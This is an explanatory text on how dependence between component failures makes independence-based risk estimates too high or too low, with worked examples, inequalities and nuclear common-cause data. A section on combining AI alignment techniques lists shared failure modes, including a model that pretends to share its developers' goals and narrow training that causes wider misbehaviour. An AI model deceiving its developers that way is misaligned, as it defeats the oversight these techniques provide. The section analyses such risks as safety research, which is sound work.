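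Esary and colleagues showed that independent variables are associated, and that any nondecreasing functions of associated variables are also associated. An analyst can therefore establish that failures are associated by listing independent root causes and checking that adding a root cause never prevents a component from failing. In the overheating example, the root causes are overheating and 100 hidden weaknesses, each present with probability 0.1. A component fails if the machine overheats and the component's own weakness is present. Adding a cause never prevents a failure, so the failures are associated, whatever the probabilities. The condition would not hold if a power surge could trip a breaker and so prevent a motor from burning out.

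Esary and colleagues prove that the states of a single component at any set of times are also associated, if it breaks down and is repaired at constant rates. Suppose such a component works 99% of the time and an inspector checks it ten times. Assuming independence gives a 9.6% chance that at least one check finds it broken. The true chance is lower, and is close to 1% if all the checks fall within an hour and repairs take days.

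Theodore Harris proved the central inequality in 1960 while studying how fluid spreads through a random network. *Conditional Park–Pham Bounds under Positive Correlation* (2024) states it for a random set that includes each element independently. If adding elements to the set can never undo either of two events, the probability that both occur is at least the product of their probabilities.

Harris's inequality tightens the upper limit for the earlier example of 100 radios, where each pair has a link with probability 0.07. Removing a link can never reconnect a radio that is cut off, so the failures are associated and the independence estimate is a proven upper limit. This lowers the upper limit from 0.0758, the sum of the individual probabilities, to 0.0730. The lower limit from pairs was 0.0728, so the two limits now agree to within half a percent.

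In 1971 Cees Fortuin, Pieter Kasteleyn and Jean Ginibre extended Harris's result to root causes that are not independent. Their condition, known as the FKG condition, is that for any two patterns of causes, x and y, the probability of the pattern containing every cause in x or y, times the probability of the pattern containing only the causes they share, must be at least P(x) × P(y). The condition can also be applied directly to failures. For the pump and the valve, it requires P(both fail) × P(neither fails) to be at least P(only the pump fails) × P(only the valve fails). The first product is 0.04 × 0.84 = 0.0336 and the second is 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036, so the condition holds. With only two components, the FKG condition, association and a covariance of zero or more are all equivalent.

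Association is a stronger condition than is needed to show that assuming independence overestimates a series system's risk. *On the association and other forms of positive dependence for Feller processes* (2018) treats it as the strongest of several kinds of positive dependence, with positive correlation among the weakest. Positive upper orthant dependence lies in between. It requires the probability that every component outlasts its own chosen time to be at least the product of the separate probabilities. *Use of stochastic orders and statistical dependence in error analysis* (2025) links this property to the direction of the error in a series system. But the property nearly restates the conclusion, and an analyst who could verify it directly would hardly need the independence estimate. Association is more useful because an analyst can often establish it from a diagram of causes.

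### Failures defined by limits on measurements

Some components fail when a measurement is too far from its target in either direction. Suppose a lathe cuts 100 shafts, and a shaft fails if its diameter is more than 3.29 standard deviations above or below the target. If the errors are normally distributed around the target, each shaft fails with probability 0.001. Errors from the same lathe are probably correlated, and the correlations may be unknown.

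In 1967 Zbyněk Šidák and C. G. Khatri independently proved an inequality that makes the correlations irrelevant to the direction of the error. Let X_1, …, X_n be jointly normal with mean zero, which means that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve centred on zero. Then, for any limits a_i of zero or more,

P(|X_1| ≤ a_1, …, |X_n| ≤ a_n) ≥ P(|X_1| ≤ a_1) × … × P(|X_n| ≤ a_n).

The probability that at least one shaft is unusable is therefore at most 0.0952. This bound holds even if the errors are negatively correlated. With two shafts, this is because reversing the sign of one error makes a negative correlation positive without changing either absolute value. With three or more, it may be impossible to make every correlation positive by reversing signs, so the theorem is needed.

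*Applications of Royen's Gaussian Correlation Inequality in high-dimensional testing* (Jin, Ke and Wang, 2026) applies the inequality to statistical tests that reject a hypothesis when a normally distributed measurement is too far from zero. The Šidák correction, which divides the allowed probability of a false rejection among the tests as if they were independent, is valid for these tests under any correlations. Researchers can therefore give each test a slightly larger share than the union bound allows, without assuming independence.

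The inequality also holds for more complicated limits. For example, a drilled hole might be acceptable if its centre lies within a circle around the target, which restricts two measurements at once. Under the Gaussian correlation inequality, the probability of landing in all the acceptable regions is at least the product of the separate probabilities, provided each region is convex (with no dents or holes) and symmetric about the target. This was a conjecture for more than 50 years until Royen proved it in *A simple proof of the Gaussian correlation conjecture* (2014), along with an extension to a family of gamma distributions.

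Latała and Matlak (2015), in *Royen's proof of the Gaussian correlation inequality*, explain the argument for normal variables. Any symmetric convex region is an intersection of strips of the form |X_i| ≤ a_i, so it is enough to compare two groups of such limits. Royen multiplies every covariance between the groups by a number τ. The groups are independent at τ = 0, where the product rule is exact, and have their actual covariances at τ = 1. He proves that the probability of staying within all the limits never falls as τ rises from 0 to 1. *Gaussian Correlation via Inverse Brascamp-Lieb* (2025) gives a newer proof that works directly with a wider class of functions than Royen's, but only for normal variables.

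We can know that the product rule overestimates the risk without knowing by how much. Jin and colleagues simulated a test on 50 normal measurements that raises a false alarm if the largest absolute value, the absolute value of the sum or the sum of squares exceeds its limit. They set the limits so that the product rule gave a false-alarm probability of about 0.05. The simulated rate was 0.047 when the measurements were independent and 0.029 when every pair had a correlation of 0.3, so in the correlated case the product rule was too high by a factor of 1.7.

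The guarantee can disappear if failure means exceeding a limit in one direction only. A 1962 result by David Slepian implies that the independence estimate is still conservative if no correlation is negative. But if one part fails when the temperature is too high and another when it is too low, the failures are mutually exclusive, and assuming independence underestimates the risk, as it did for the battery and the seal. Jin and colleagues conjecture that, with equal limits, the worst case for n measurements is a correlation of −1/(n − 1) between every two of them. They prove this for up to four measurements.

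### Positive correlation of every pair is not enough

Suppose a machine needs all three of its pumps. A power cut stops all three in 30% of runs. In another 60%, exactly one pump fails, and each is equally likely to be the one. In the remaining 10%, no pump fails.

Each pump fails with probability 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Any two fail together with probability 0.3, which is more than the 0.25 expected under independence, so every pair has a positive correlation of 0.2. Yet the machine fails with probability 0.9, which is higher than the independence estimate of 1 − 0.5^3 = 0.875.

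| Pumps that fail | Runs out of 1,000 if failures are independent | Runs out of 1,000 in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 100 |
| 1 | 375 | 600 |
| 2 | 375 | 0 |
| 3 | 125 | 300 |

The power cut causes all the joint failures. A run in which three pumps fail counts as a joint failure for all three pairs, which is enough to make every pair positively correlated. The other failures never coincide, so they affect more runs than independent failures would.

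The guarantee breaks down at the third pump in the chain of conditional probabilities. The first two pumps both work in 30% of runs, and the third fails in two thirds of those, although its overall failure probability is 0.5. In the formula for three components, the term that compares pump 1 with the other two together is −0.05, and the term for pumps 2 and 3 is only +0.025. The FKG condition does not hold either, because the probability is 0.2 that only pump 1 fails and 0.2 that only pump 2 fails, but zero that exactly those two fail.

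Li constructs two cases in which each of three steps fails with probability 0.5 and any two fail together with probability 0.27, a correlation of 0.08. The probability of at least one failure is 0.73 in one case and 0.96 in the other, while assuming independence gives 0.875. An analyst with data only on single steps and pairs could not tell the two cases apart, so finding every pair positively correlated would not show whether the independence estimate was too high or too low.

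These examples use very high failure probabilities. For rare failures the possible underestimate is small, because the truth can't exceed the sum.

### How large the overestimate can be

The independence estimate is never more than n times too high, because it is at most the sum of the p_i and the true probability is at least the largest p_i. If the components all have the same failure probability p and always fail together, the estimate is too high by a factor of (1 − (1 − p)^n)/p, which approaches n as p becomes small. For 100 components, the factor is 63 when p = 0.01, 95 when p = 0.001 and 99.5 when p = 0.0001. The relative overestimate grows as the components become more reliable because the independence estimate is less limited by its maximum of 1.

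For a given common cause, the overestimate grows with the number of components. The next table uses the same overheating example, with a 1 in 100 chance of overheating and a 0.1 probability that each component fails if overheating occurs.

| Components | P(at least one fails) | Independence estimate | Too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0019 | 0.0020 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.0065 | 0.0100 | 1.5 |
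| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0952 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.632 | 63 |

The true probability levels off at 0.01, the probability of overheating, while the independence estimate keeps rising towards 1. Beyond about 50 components, adding more hardly changes the machine's risk, because an overheated run would almost certainly fail without them.

### When an overestimate misleads a decision

Engineers often want a risk estimate that errs on the high side. Esary and colleagues call their reliability bound conservative, "as is usually desired in practice".

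But an overestimate can lead to unnecessary precautions. Li considers a security system that classifies network traffic in three steps. Each step lists possible answers and fails if the list omits the right one. If the whole system is allowed a failure probability of 0.10, dividing it equally gives each step only about 0.033, so the lists must be longer and the system has to pass more cases to human analysts. If the steps tend to fail on the same traffic, some of that work is unnecessary, though Li doesn't measure how much.

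Assuming independence can also rank two machines in the wrong order, even when it doesn't underestimate the risk of either. Suppose a buyer can choose between the overheating machine with 100 components and a machine with 20 components that fail independently, each with probability 0.002. The independence estimates are 0.0952 and 0.039, so the smaller machine looks safer. The true probabilities are 0.010 and 0.039, so the larger machine's risk is actually about a quarter of the smaller one's.

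Assuming independence can also mislead someone choosing between repairs. The owner of the overheating machine could buy tougher components that fail half as often when hot, or a better fan that halves the chance of overheating. Either would cut each component's failure probability to 0.0005 and the independence estimate to 0.049, so the two look equally good. But the fan cuts the machine's actual failure probability from 0.0100 to 0.0050, while the tougher components cut it only to 0.0099, because with 100 components that each have a 0.05 chance of failing in an overheated run, at least one failure is still almost certain.

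Assuming independence underestimates the components' failure probability when the operator infers it from the machine's failure rate. Suppose the operator knows only that the machine fails in 1% of runs. Under independence, solving 1 − (1 − p)^100 = 0.01 gives p = 0.0001 for each component, a tenth of the true figure. The operator would then order about 1,000 spare parts for the next 100,000 runs, but the machine would need 10,000.

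## When assuming independence underestimates the risk

### Failures that avoid one another

A depot has ten vans and sends one for servicing each day, in rotation, so each van is off the road with probability 0.1. A job that needs all ten can never go ahead, because one van is always missing. A manager who assumed independence would calculate the probability that at least one van is missing as only 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.651, and would expect a full fleet about one day in three.

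Independent absences would sometimes fall on the same day and leave other days free. The rota prevents this, so the same number of absences affects as many days as possible. Any negative dependence between two components raises the probability that at least one of them fails, because they fail together less often than they would if they were independent.

Record-keeping can make failures mutually exclusive even when their causes overlap. Suppose a delivery firm records one reason for each late parcel, and five reasons each account for 10% of all parcels. Adding the five figures gives the exact share of parcels that are late, 50%. The independence formula gives 41%, because it subtracts overlaps that the firm has already removed by choosing one reason per parcel. The sum is also exact for a machine that switches itself off at the first failure, since no second component can fail in that run.

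### The limit of 1.58 for series systems

In a series system, the true failure probability can exceed the independence estimate only by a limited factor. The true probability is at most the sum S of the individual failure probabilities, and at most 1. The independence estimate is at least 1 − e^(−S). Therefore

true probability / independence estimate ≤ (the smaller of S and 1) / (1 − e^(−S)).

While S is below 1, the right-hand side is S/(1 − e^(−S)). The denominator starts at zero and flattens as S grows, so it grows proportionally more slowly than S and the ratio rises. Once S passes 1, the numerator stays at 1 while the denominator keeps growing, so the ratio falls. The ratio is therefore largest at S = 1, where it equals 1/(1 − 1/e) = e/(e − 1), or about 1.58.

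For a known number of components n, the limit is slightly lower, at 1/(1 − (1 − 1/n)^n), which is 1.33 for two components and 1.54 for ten. *Counterexample to a conjecture on the pairwise independent correlation gap using AI* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2026) cites this limit as a known result. The ten vans reach it exactly, since 1/0.651 = 1.54, so no pattern of failures among ten components could make the independence estimate worse by this measure.

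The possible overestimate is far larger. The next table compares the two for 100 equally reliable components.

| Sum S | Independence estimate | Too low by at most a factor of | Too high by at most a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00995 | 1.005 | 99.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.0952 | 1.05 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 0.394 | 1.27 | 79 |
| 1 | 0.634 | 1.58 | 63 |
| 2 | 0.867 | 1.15 | 43 |

For the machine whose components each fail with probability 0.001, an engineer worried about negative dependence can use the sum of the failure probabilities, which is only 5% higher than the independence estimate.

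The limit of 1.58 applies to the probability of failure, not the probability of success. For the depot, assuming independence gives a 0.349 chance of a full fleet when the real chance is zero, so no finite factor bounds the error. Someone who earns money only when everything works could lose a lot by assuming independence when S is large.

### The correlation gap

The same limit holds for many costs besides outright failure. *Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2009) measures how much a planner risks by ignoring correlations. Its measure, the correlation gap, is the expected cost under the worst possible dependence divided by the expected cost under independence, with the individual probabilities held fixed. If the cost is 1 when anything fails and 0 otherwise, the correlation gap is the ratio in the proof above. To show that the limit cannot be improved,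 the paper uses n events of probability 1/n, exactly one of which happens each time, as with the vans.

The gap is at most e/(e − 1), about 1.58, for every cost that is nondecreasing and submodular. Nondecreasing means that an extra failure never lowers the cost. Submodular means that an extra failure never adds more to the cost when more components have already failed. Suppose a repair firm charges $500 for a visit and $50 for each broken part. The first failure costs $550 and each further one only $50, so the expected bill is at most 58% higher than it would be if failures were independent. *Combinatorial Prophet Inequalities* (2016) credits the inequality to earlier work by Calinescu and colleagues. Agrawal and colleagues rediscovered it and gave it its present name.

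Checking that every pair of components is independent doesn't rule out an underestimate. Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, find the highest possible probability of at least one failure when every pair is exactly independent. If p_max is the largest individual failure probability, it is

S − p_max × (S − p_max),

or 1 if the other components' probabilities add up to more than 1. Ten components with probability 0.1 each could therefore fail at least once with probability 0.91, well above the 0.651 for full independence. For the machine with 100 components, the formula gives 0.0999, which is hardly below the sum of 0.1. The union bound is never more than 4/3 of this value, so independent pairs can lower the worst case by at most a quarter.

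In 2025 the same two researchers conjectured that the factor of 4/3 holds for every nondecreasing submodular cost. Ramachandra and Natarajan later gave the conjecture to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in a single prompt, and in 12 minutes it produced a counterexample with five events and a ratio of 640/479, or about 1.336. Ramachandra (2026), in *Dimension Dependent Correlation Gap Bounds under Restricted Independence*, then proved, partly with AI, that 4/3 is correct for four events and that the ratio can approach e/(e − 1) as the number of events grows. So for some costs, knowing that all pairs are independent lowers the worst case by as much as knowing that all the events are mutually independent.

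### Redundant systems and the beta factor

Assuming independence underestimates the risk in a redundant system when component failures are positively dependent. For two components, the error is the same size as in a series system, equal to the covariance of the failures, but has the opposite sign. The relative error is usually much larger because the probability that both components fail is usually much smaller than the probability that at least one does.

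Suppose a reactor has two shutdown channels, either of which can stop it, and each fails with probability p = 0.01. If they fail independently, both fail with probability 0.0001. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a common cause that disables both, such as a flood or a technician who miscalibrates both in the same way. Engineers call this fraction the beta factor, β. It splits each channel's failure probability into a shared part, βp = 0.001, and a separate part, (1 − β)p = 0.009. Both channels fail if the common cause occurs or if each fails for its own reasons, so

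P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011.

Ignoring the common cause underestimates the probability that both channels fail by a factor of 11. It overestimates the probability that at least one fails by only about 5%, giving 0.0199 instead of 0.0189.

The model also shows how little extra channels may help. The next table assumes that the common cause disables every channel.

| Channels | All fail, if independent | All fail, with β = 0.1 |
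|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00100 |

A second channel cuts the risk to about a ninth. A third cuts the remaining risk by only 7%, because nearly all of it comes from the common cause. Keeping the channels in separate rooms, or having different people calibrate them, could reduce the risk more than adding a fourth.

The relative error grows as components become more reliable. For small p, the true probability that both channels fail is roughly 1 + β/p times the independence estimate. With β = 0.1, this factor is 11 at p = 0.01 and about 100 at p = 0.001. It has no constant upper bound such as 1.58. If n channels always fail together, the independence estimate is too low by a factor of 1/p^(n−1), which is 10,000 for three channels with p = 0.01. If the failures are associated, the independence estimate never exceeds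 the true probability that all of them occur.

Such an error can lead to a bad decision. Agrawal and colleagues give an example in which a planner buys network capacity for n customers, each of whom needs one unit with probability 1/2. With ten customers, nine units cost 9 in advance, ten cost 12, and buying a missing unit later costs 1,024. If demands are independent, all ten customers need a unit with probability 1/1,024, so buying nine has an expected cost of 10 and looks better than buying ten. If the customers either all need a unit or all need none, the expected cost of buying nine is 521. The extra unit is needed only when all ten customers need one, so the cost is not submodular and the limit of 1.58 doesn't apply.

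### Measured values from nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps a database of common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several similar components. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) uses the database's records from 2006 to 2020 to estimate how often these failures occur, and reports the estimates as alpha factors. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an alpha factor as the share of failure events in which exactly a given number of components fail.

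An alpha factor for two components differs from the beta factor used above. If 1 failure event in 100 disables both components, the 100 events contain 101 component failures, of which 2 are shared. Beta is therefore about 2%, or twice the alpha factor. This doubling applies to components tested at the same time. The standard guidance distinguishes these from components tested in turn, as Degonish (2026) notes in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*.

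| Component and type of failure | Failure events that disable both of two components | Resulting β | Both fail, if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor-driven pumps that fail to start | 1.1% | 2.1% | 0.0003 |
| Motor-driven pumps that stop in normally running systems | 2.1% | 4.0% | 0.0005 |
| Travelling screens that clog in extreme conditions | 15.3% | 27% | 0.0027 |

Travelling screens filter debris from a plant's water intake, and the same debris can clog several of them at once. Their beta factor is more than ten times the 2.1% for pumps failing to start. Even at 2.1%, if each pump has a failure probability of 0.001, two pumps both fail about 22 times as often as independence implies.

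These estimates are uncertain because common-cause failures are rare. The estimate for pumps that fail to start is based on four common-cause events in 15 years, and its 90% interval is 0.2% to 2.6%. For pumps that fail within their first hour of running, the estimate is 0.8% even though the database has no common-cause events, because Ma and Kvarfordt start from an industry-wide average and adjust it to each component's record. If a component has few failures, its estimate stays close to the average. For pairs, that average was about 2% of failure events in the 1997–2015 data, down from 4% in the 1991–2005 data.

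The number of recorded common-cause events fell from 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. The decline is good for safety, but Ma and colleagues warn that it will make future estimates harder, and that they may need a new method. They also find large differences between causes. For pumps that fail to start, 3.5% of events with an environmental cause disable both pumps, compared with 1.1% of events overall. A plant next to a silty river may therefore need a higher beta factor than the national average.

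### Systems that need k of n components

Many systems tolerate some component failures but not all. For these systems, positive dependence between failures can raise or lower the risk, depending on how many they tolerate.

Suppose each of 100 servers is down 10% of the time, so that on average 10 are down. A service that needs at least 80 servers fails when 21 or more are down. This happens only 0.08% of the time if the servers fail independently, but 10% of the time if they all go down together, so assuming independence underestimates the risk by a factor of more than 100. A service that needs at least 95 servers fails when 6 or more are down. This happens 94% of the time if the servers fail independently, but only 10% of the time if they all go down together, so assuming independence overestimates the risk by a factor of about nine.

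Positive dependence doesn't change the average number of servers down, but it makes unusually high and unusually low numbers more common. This makes the service more likely to go down if it can tolerate more than the average number of failures, and less likely if it can't tolerate even the average.

This rule of thumb has exceptions. Suppose a plant needs two of its three pumps. All three fail together in 1% of runs, and exactly one fails in another 27%, each pump equally often. Each pump then fails with probability 0.1, and each pair fails together with probability 0.01, as under independence. The plant fails in 1% of runs, while assuming full independence gives 2.8%. The average number of failures is 0.3, far below the two needed to stop the plant, but assuming independence still overestimates the risk because all three pairs fail in the same runs.

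### Shared failure modes of AI alignment techniques

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the redundancy argument to alignment techniques, which are ways of building or training AI systems so that they don't cause harm. No known technique is fully reliable, so developers increasingly plan to combine several, each meant to be sufficient by itself. If ten techniques each have a 0.1 probability of failing, the probability that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion when their failures are independent, but 0.1 when they always fail together.

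Dung and Mai compare seven techniques against seven failure modes to see which techniques might fail together. A failure mode is a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. They infer from published research which conditions threaten which techniques, and do not measure joint failures.

Three of the techniques fit easily into the way developers already train models. One trains the model on human ratings of its answers, another on ratings by a second AI, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. By their analysis, five of the seven conditions threaten all three techniques:

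- The model's abilities become very great or improve in sudden jumps.
- The model learns early on to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave more widely.
- Judging an answer turns out to be little easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over safely to new situations.

Other combinations share fewer weaknesses. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty. Only the last condition in the list clearly threatens both techniques. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them, although they knew of no highly capable general system trained with debate.

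They also argue that a less reliable technique can be the better addition if it fails under different conditions. Suppose the existing technique fails with probability 0.1. Adding one that fails with probability 0.05, but only when the first does, lowers the overall risk to 0.05. Adding one that fails independently with probability 0.3 lowers it to 0.03, even though that technique fails six times as often.

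Counting shared failure modes isn't enough to estimate the risk. Suppose one shared condition arises with probability 0.05, and ten techniques fail independently of one another once it has arisen. If each then fails with probability 0.5, all ten fail with probability about 0.00005. If each fails with probability 0.9, the probability that all ten fail is about 0.017, more than 300 times higher. Dung and Mai would record the same shared failure mode in both cases. They call their analysis exploratory and their list of conditions incomplete. Their analysis gives good reason to doubt the figure of 1 in 10 billion, but doesn't provide a replacement.

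### When one failure overloads the rest

A calculation can also come out too low because the individual probabilities are wrong. Suppose two pumps share a load, and either can keep a plant running. In bench tests at half load, each fails with probability 0.01. But if one fails in the plant, the other has to carry the full load and then fails with probability 0.2. Multiplying the bench figures gives 0.0001 for the probability that both fail. The true probability is

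0.0001 + 0.0198 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0041,

where 0.0198 is the probability that exactly one pump fails at half load. The bench calculation is about 40 times too low.

Only a small part of this error comes from the inputs. Counting the overload failures raises each pump's individual failure probability to 0.012 and the product to 0.00014. The remaining factor of 28 comes from dependence, so an engineer who used each pump's service record instead of the bench tests would still greatly underestimate the risk by multiplying.

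If the plant needed both pumps, the overload wouldn't affect its failure probability, because the plant would already have stopped when the first pump failed. The sum of the bench figures, 0.02, would still be an upper limit. The sum can be too low when the overload starts with something the analyst hasn't counted as a failure. Suppose the machine with 100 components also has a cooling fan that nobody put on the list. The fan stops in 5% of runs, and the heat then destroys every component. The bench figures add up to 0.1, but if the components otherwise fail independently, the machine fails with probability 0.14. Adding the fan to the list raises the sum to 0.15, which is again an upper limit.

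The calculated bound can also be too low when an analyst adds up failure probabilities for redundant groups that were computed by assuming independence within each group. Suppose a plant has ten of the load-sharing pairs and stops if it loses any one pair. Using 0.0001 for each pair gives an upper bound of 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001, but if the pairs are independent of one another, the true probability is about 0.04. The union bound holds when the correct probability is used for each pair, which gives a sum of 0.041.

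Control systems that combine hardware and software can have the same problem. The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (2026) warns that traditional risk models often treat hardware and software failures as independent and "may underestimate the risk of cascading failures". It examines 636 events that probably involved digital equipment in US nuclear plants, and classes 489 as hardware-related and 178 as software-related. These add up to 667, so at least 31 events were classed as both. The records rarely show whether one failure led to the other, because the cause is unknown for 88% of the hardware-related events and 61% of the software-related ones.

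## Narrowing the estimate with data on joint failures

### Testing the assembled system

An engineer who can run the whole machine under realistic conditions can estimate its failure probability without knowing how its components depend on one another. If the machine breaks down in 12 of 1,000 runs, the estimate is 0.012, regardless of which components failed.

A reliable machine will often get through a test without breaking down at all. That doesn't show that its failure probability is zero, but it does limit how high the probability can plausibly be. If the machine fails with probability q, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − q)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for q gives an upper limit at 95% confidence:

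q ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For more than about 30 runs, this is close to 3/n. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, gives the number of failure-free trials needed for three common targets: 29 for a failure rate below 0.10, 299 for 0.01 and 2,995 for 0.001. The 95% means that a machine with a failure probability of 0.01 or more would pass the 299-run test at most 5% of the time.

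The test also rejects many good machines. A machine with a failure probability of 0.005, half the target, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. An engineer can instead plan 473 runs and allow one failure. This plan supports the same claim, and the same machine has a 32% chance of passing. But the engineer has to choose the plan in advance. Someone who plans 299 runs and extends the test to 473 after seeing a failure gives a bad machine a second chance to pass, so a machine with a failure probability of 0.01 passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

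Suppose the engineer wants to show that the machine with 100 components fails with probability below 0.01, but can test only single components. By the union bound, it is enough to show that each component's failure probability is below 0.0001. The formula then requires 29,956 clean trials per component, or about 3 million in total, whereas the 299 runs of the whole machine contain only 29,900 component trials. The 3 million trials give 95% confidence only in each limit separately. To have 95% confidence in all 100 limits at once, the engineer can divide the 5% allowance for error equally among the components, which raises the total to about 7.6 million trials.

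Most of this testing is needed only because each component requires a separate guarantee. If only the sum matters, 300 clean trials of each component are enough, provided the tests are independent. If the sum were 0.01 or more, the chance that all 30,000 trials came out clean would be at most e^(−3), or just under 5%.

Component tests still can't show how much the failures overlap. If 100 components each fail with probability 0.001 and always fail together, their probabilities add up to 0.1, and component testing can't bring the limit below that. But the assembled machine fails with probability only 0.001, so it has a 74% chance of passing the 299-run test.

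Srivastava notes that the formula assumes the trials are independent and come from the conditions of actual use. A machine that fails only when it overheats could complete 299 runs in a cool workshop and still be unreliable in a hot factory. Some targets would also take too long to test. Showing that a failure condition in an aircraft occurs less than once in a billion flight hours would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of flying. For such systems, and for those too expensive to test whole, analysts have to work from data on the parts.

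### Subtracting some of the pairs

The pump and the valve from the earlier examples each fail in 10 runs out of 100, and they fail together in 4. Suppose their machine also has a motor that fails in 10 runs out of 100, and the machine stops if any of the three parts fails. Engineers have tested the parts in pairs, but never all three together.

| Pair | Probability that both fail |
|---|---|
| Motor and pump | 0.06 |
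| Motor and valve | 0.05 |
| Pump and valve | 0.04 |

The individual failure probabilities sum to 0.30, and the independence estimate is 0.271. Subtracting the joint failure probabilities for all three pairs of parts from the sum gives 0.15. This is only a lower limit, known as Bonferroni's, because it leaves out any run in which all three parts fail.

If the engineers subtract only two of the pairs, a run in which all three parts fail still counts once. Subtracting the two largest gives 0.30 − 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.19, which is an upper limit on the probability that at least one part fails. In 100 runs, the motor fails in 10. Among the runs in which the motor works, the pump fails in 4 and the valve in 5. That makes at most 10 + 4 + 5 = 19 runs with a failure, and fewer if the pump and valve fail together in any run in which the motor works. The independence estimate of 0.271 is above this limit,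 so it cannot be correct for this machine.

The statistician Kounias published this kind of limit in 1968. For any number of components, choose one as the hub and subtract its joint failure probability with each of the others:

P(at least one fails) ≤ S − (sum of the hub's joint failure probabilities).

Each choice of hub gives a valid limit, so the analyst tries them all and keeps the lowest. With the pump as the hub, the limit is 0.20, and with the valve it is 0.21. The motor gives the lowest limit because it fails together with the other parts most often.

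### The spanning-tree bound

A single hub works well if one component, such as a power supply, is involved in most of the joint failures, but less well if the pump tends to fail with the motor and the valve with a sensor. Hunter in 1976 and Worsley in 1982 showed that the analyst can subtract the joint failure probabilities of any set of pairs that forms a spanning tree. If each component is drawn as a point and each chosen pair as a line between two points, the lines form a spanning tree when they connect all the points without making a closed loop. With n components, this always takes n − 1 lines.

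The limit is valid because the lines form no loops. In a run with k failures, at most k − 1 lines can join the failed components without forming a loop. The sum counts that run k times, and the subtraction removes at most k − 1 of those counts, so at least one remains. The three pairs of motor, pump and valve do form a loop, so subtracting all three can remove too much.

The lowest limit comes from the tree with the largest total joint failure probability. *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) finds it with Kruskal's algorithm, a standard method for such problems:

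1. List the pairs in order of joint failure probability, from highest to lowest.
2. Take the first pair.
3. Go down the list and take each pair, unless the pairs already taken connect its two components.
4. Stop after taking n − 1 pairs.
5. Subtract their joint failure probabilities from S.

Kruskal's algorithm always finds a tree with the largest possible total, although *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability using Partial Information* (Yang, Alajaji and Takahara, 2017) calls the resulting tree suboptimal.

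With three components, every tree has a hub, so the difference only appears with four or more. Ramachandra and Natarajan give a four-component example with individual probabilities of 0.35, 0.19, 0.13 and 0.20, which add up to 0.87. The algorithm goes through the pairs as follows.

| Pair | Joint failure probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 0.030 | Take |
| 1 and 3 | 0.022 | Take |
| 3 and 4 | 0.019 | Skip, because component 1 already connects them |
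| 2 and 4 | 0.018 | Take, and stop |
| 2 and 3 | 0.017 | Not reached |
| 1 and 2 | 0.001 | Not reached |

The tree bound is 0.87 − 0.070 = 0.800. Kounias's bound, with component 4 as the hub, is 0.803. Ramachandra and Natarajan calculate that the highest probability consistent with all the data is 0.784, so neither bound is exact here.

In this example, every pair fails together less often than independence implies. Subtracting the joint failure probabilities of all six pairs from the sum of the individual failure probabilities shows that the probability of at least one failure is at least 0.763, while the independence estimate is 0.634. Data on pairs can therefore show that the independence estimate is too low as well as too high in other cases.

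The tree bound still holds if the analyst understates the joint failure probabilities. An engineer who knows only that the motor and the pump fail together in at least 4% of runs can subtract 0.04, and subtracts zero for a pair with no data. *Polynomially computable sharp probability bounds* shows that no better upper bound exists when the joint probabilities are known only as minimum values.

An analyst can also choose the tree before collecting any data, and then needs only n − 1 joint failure probabilities. For the machine with 100 components, that means 99 instead of 4,950. The robot navigation paper does this for the risk that a robot collides somewhere along its route, treating each moment of the journey as a component. One of its bounds links each moment only to the next. This chain may not be the best tree, but collisions at neighbouring moments are likely to occur together, and the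 calculation needs no joint probabilities for moments that are far apart.

### Finding the exact range

Boole's general question was how high or low the probability of one event can be, given the probabilities of some others. In 1965 the logician Theodore Hailperin showed that this is a linear program, a problem of maximizing or minimizing a sum whose unknowns must satisfy linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns here are the probabilities of all the possible outcomes.

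The motor, pump and valve have eight possible outcomes. Their probabilities must add up to 1 and match the three individual and three pairwise failure probabilities. These seven equations leave one of the eight unknowns free, so let t be the number of runs out of 100 in which all three parts fail. The counts for the other outcomes follow by subtraction. For example, the motor and pump fail together in 6 runs, so they fail without the valve in 6 − t.

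| Parts that fail | Runs out of 100 | If t = 1 | If t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | t | 1 | 4 |
| Motor and pump only | 6 − t | 5 | 2 |
| Motor and valve only | 5 − t | 4 | 1 |
| Pump and valve only | 4 − t | 3 | 0 |
| Motor only | t − 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Pump only | t | 1 | 4 |
| Valve only | t + 1 | 2 | 5 |
| None | 85 − t | 84 | 81 |

The number of runs in each row can't be negative, so t is at least 1 (from the row for the motor alone) and at most 4 (from the row for the pump and the valve). The machine fails in 15 + t runs, so its failure probability is between 0.16 and 0.19.

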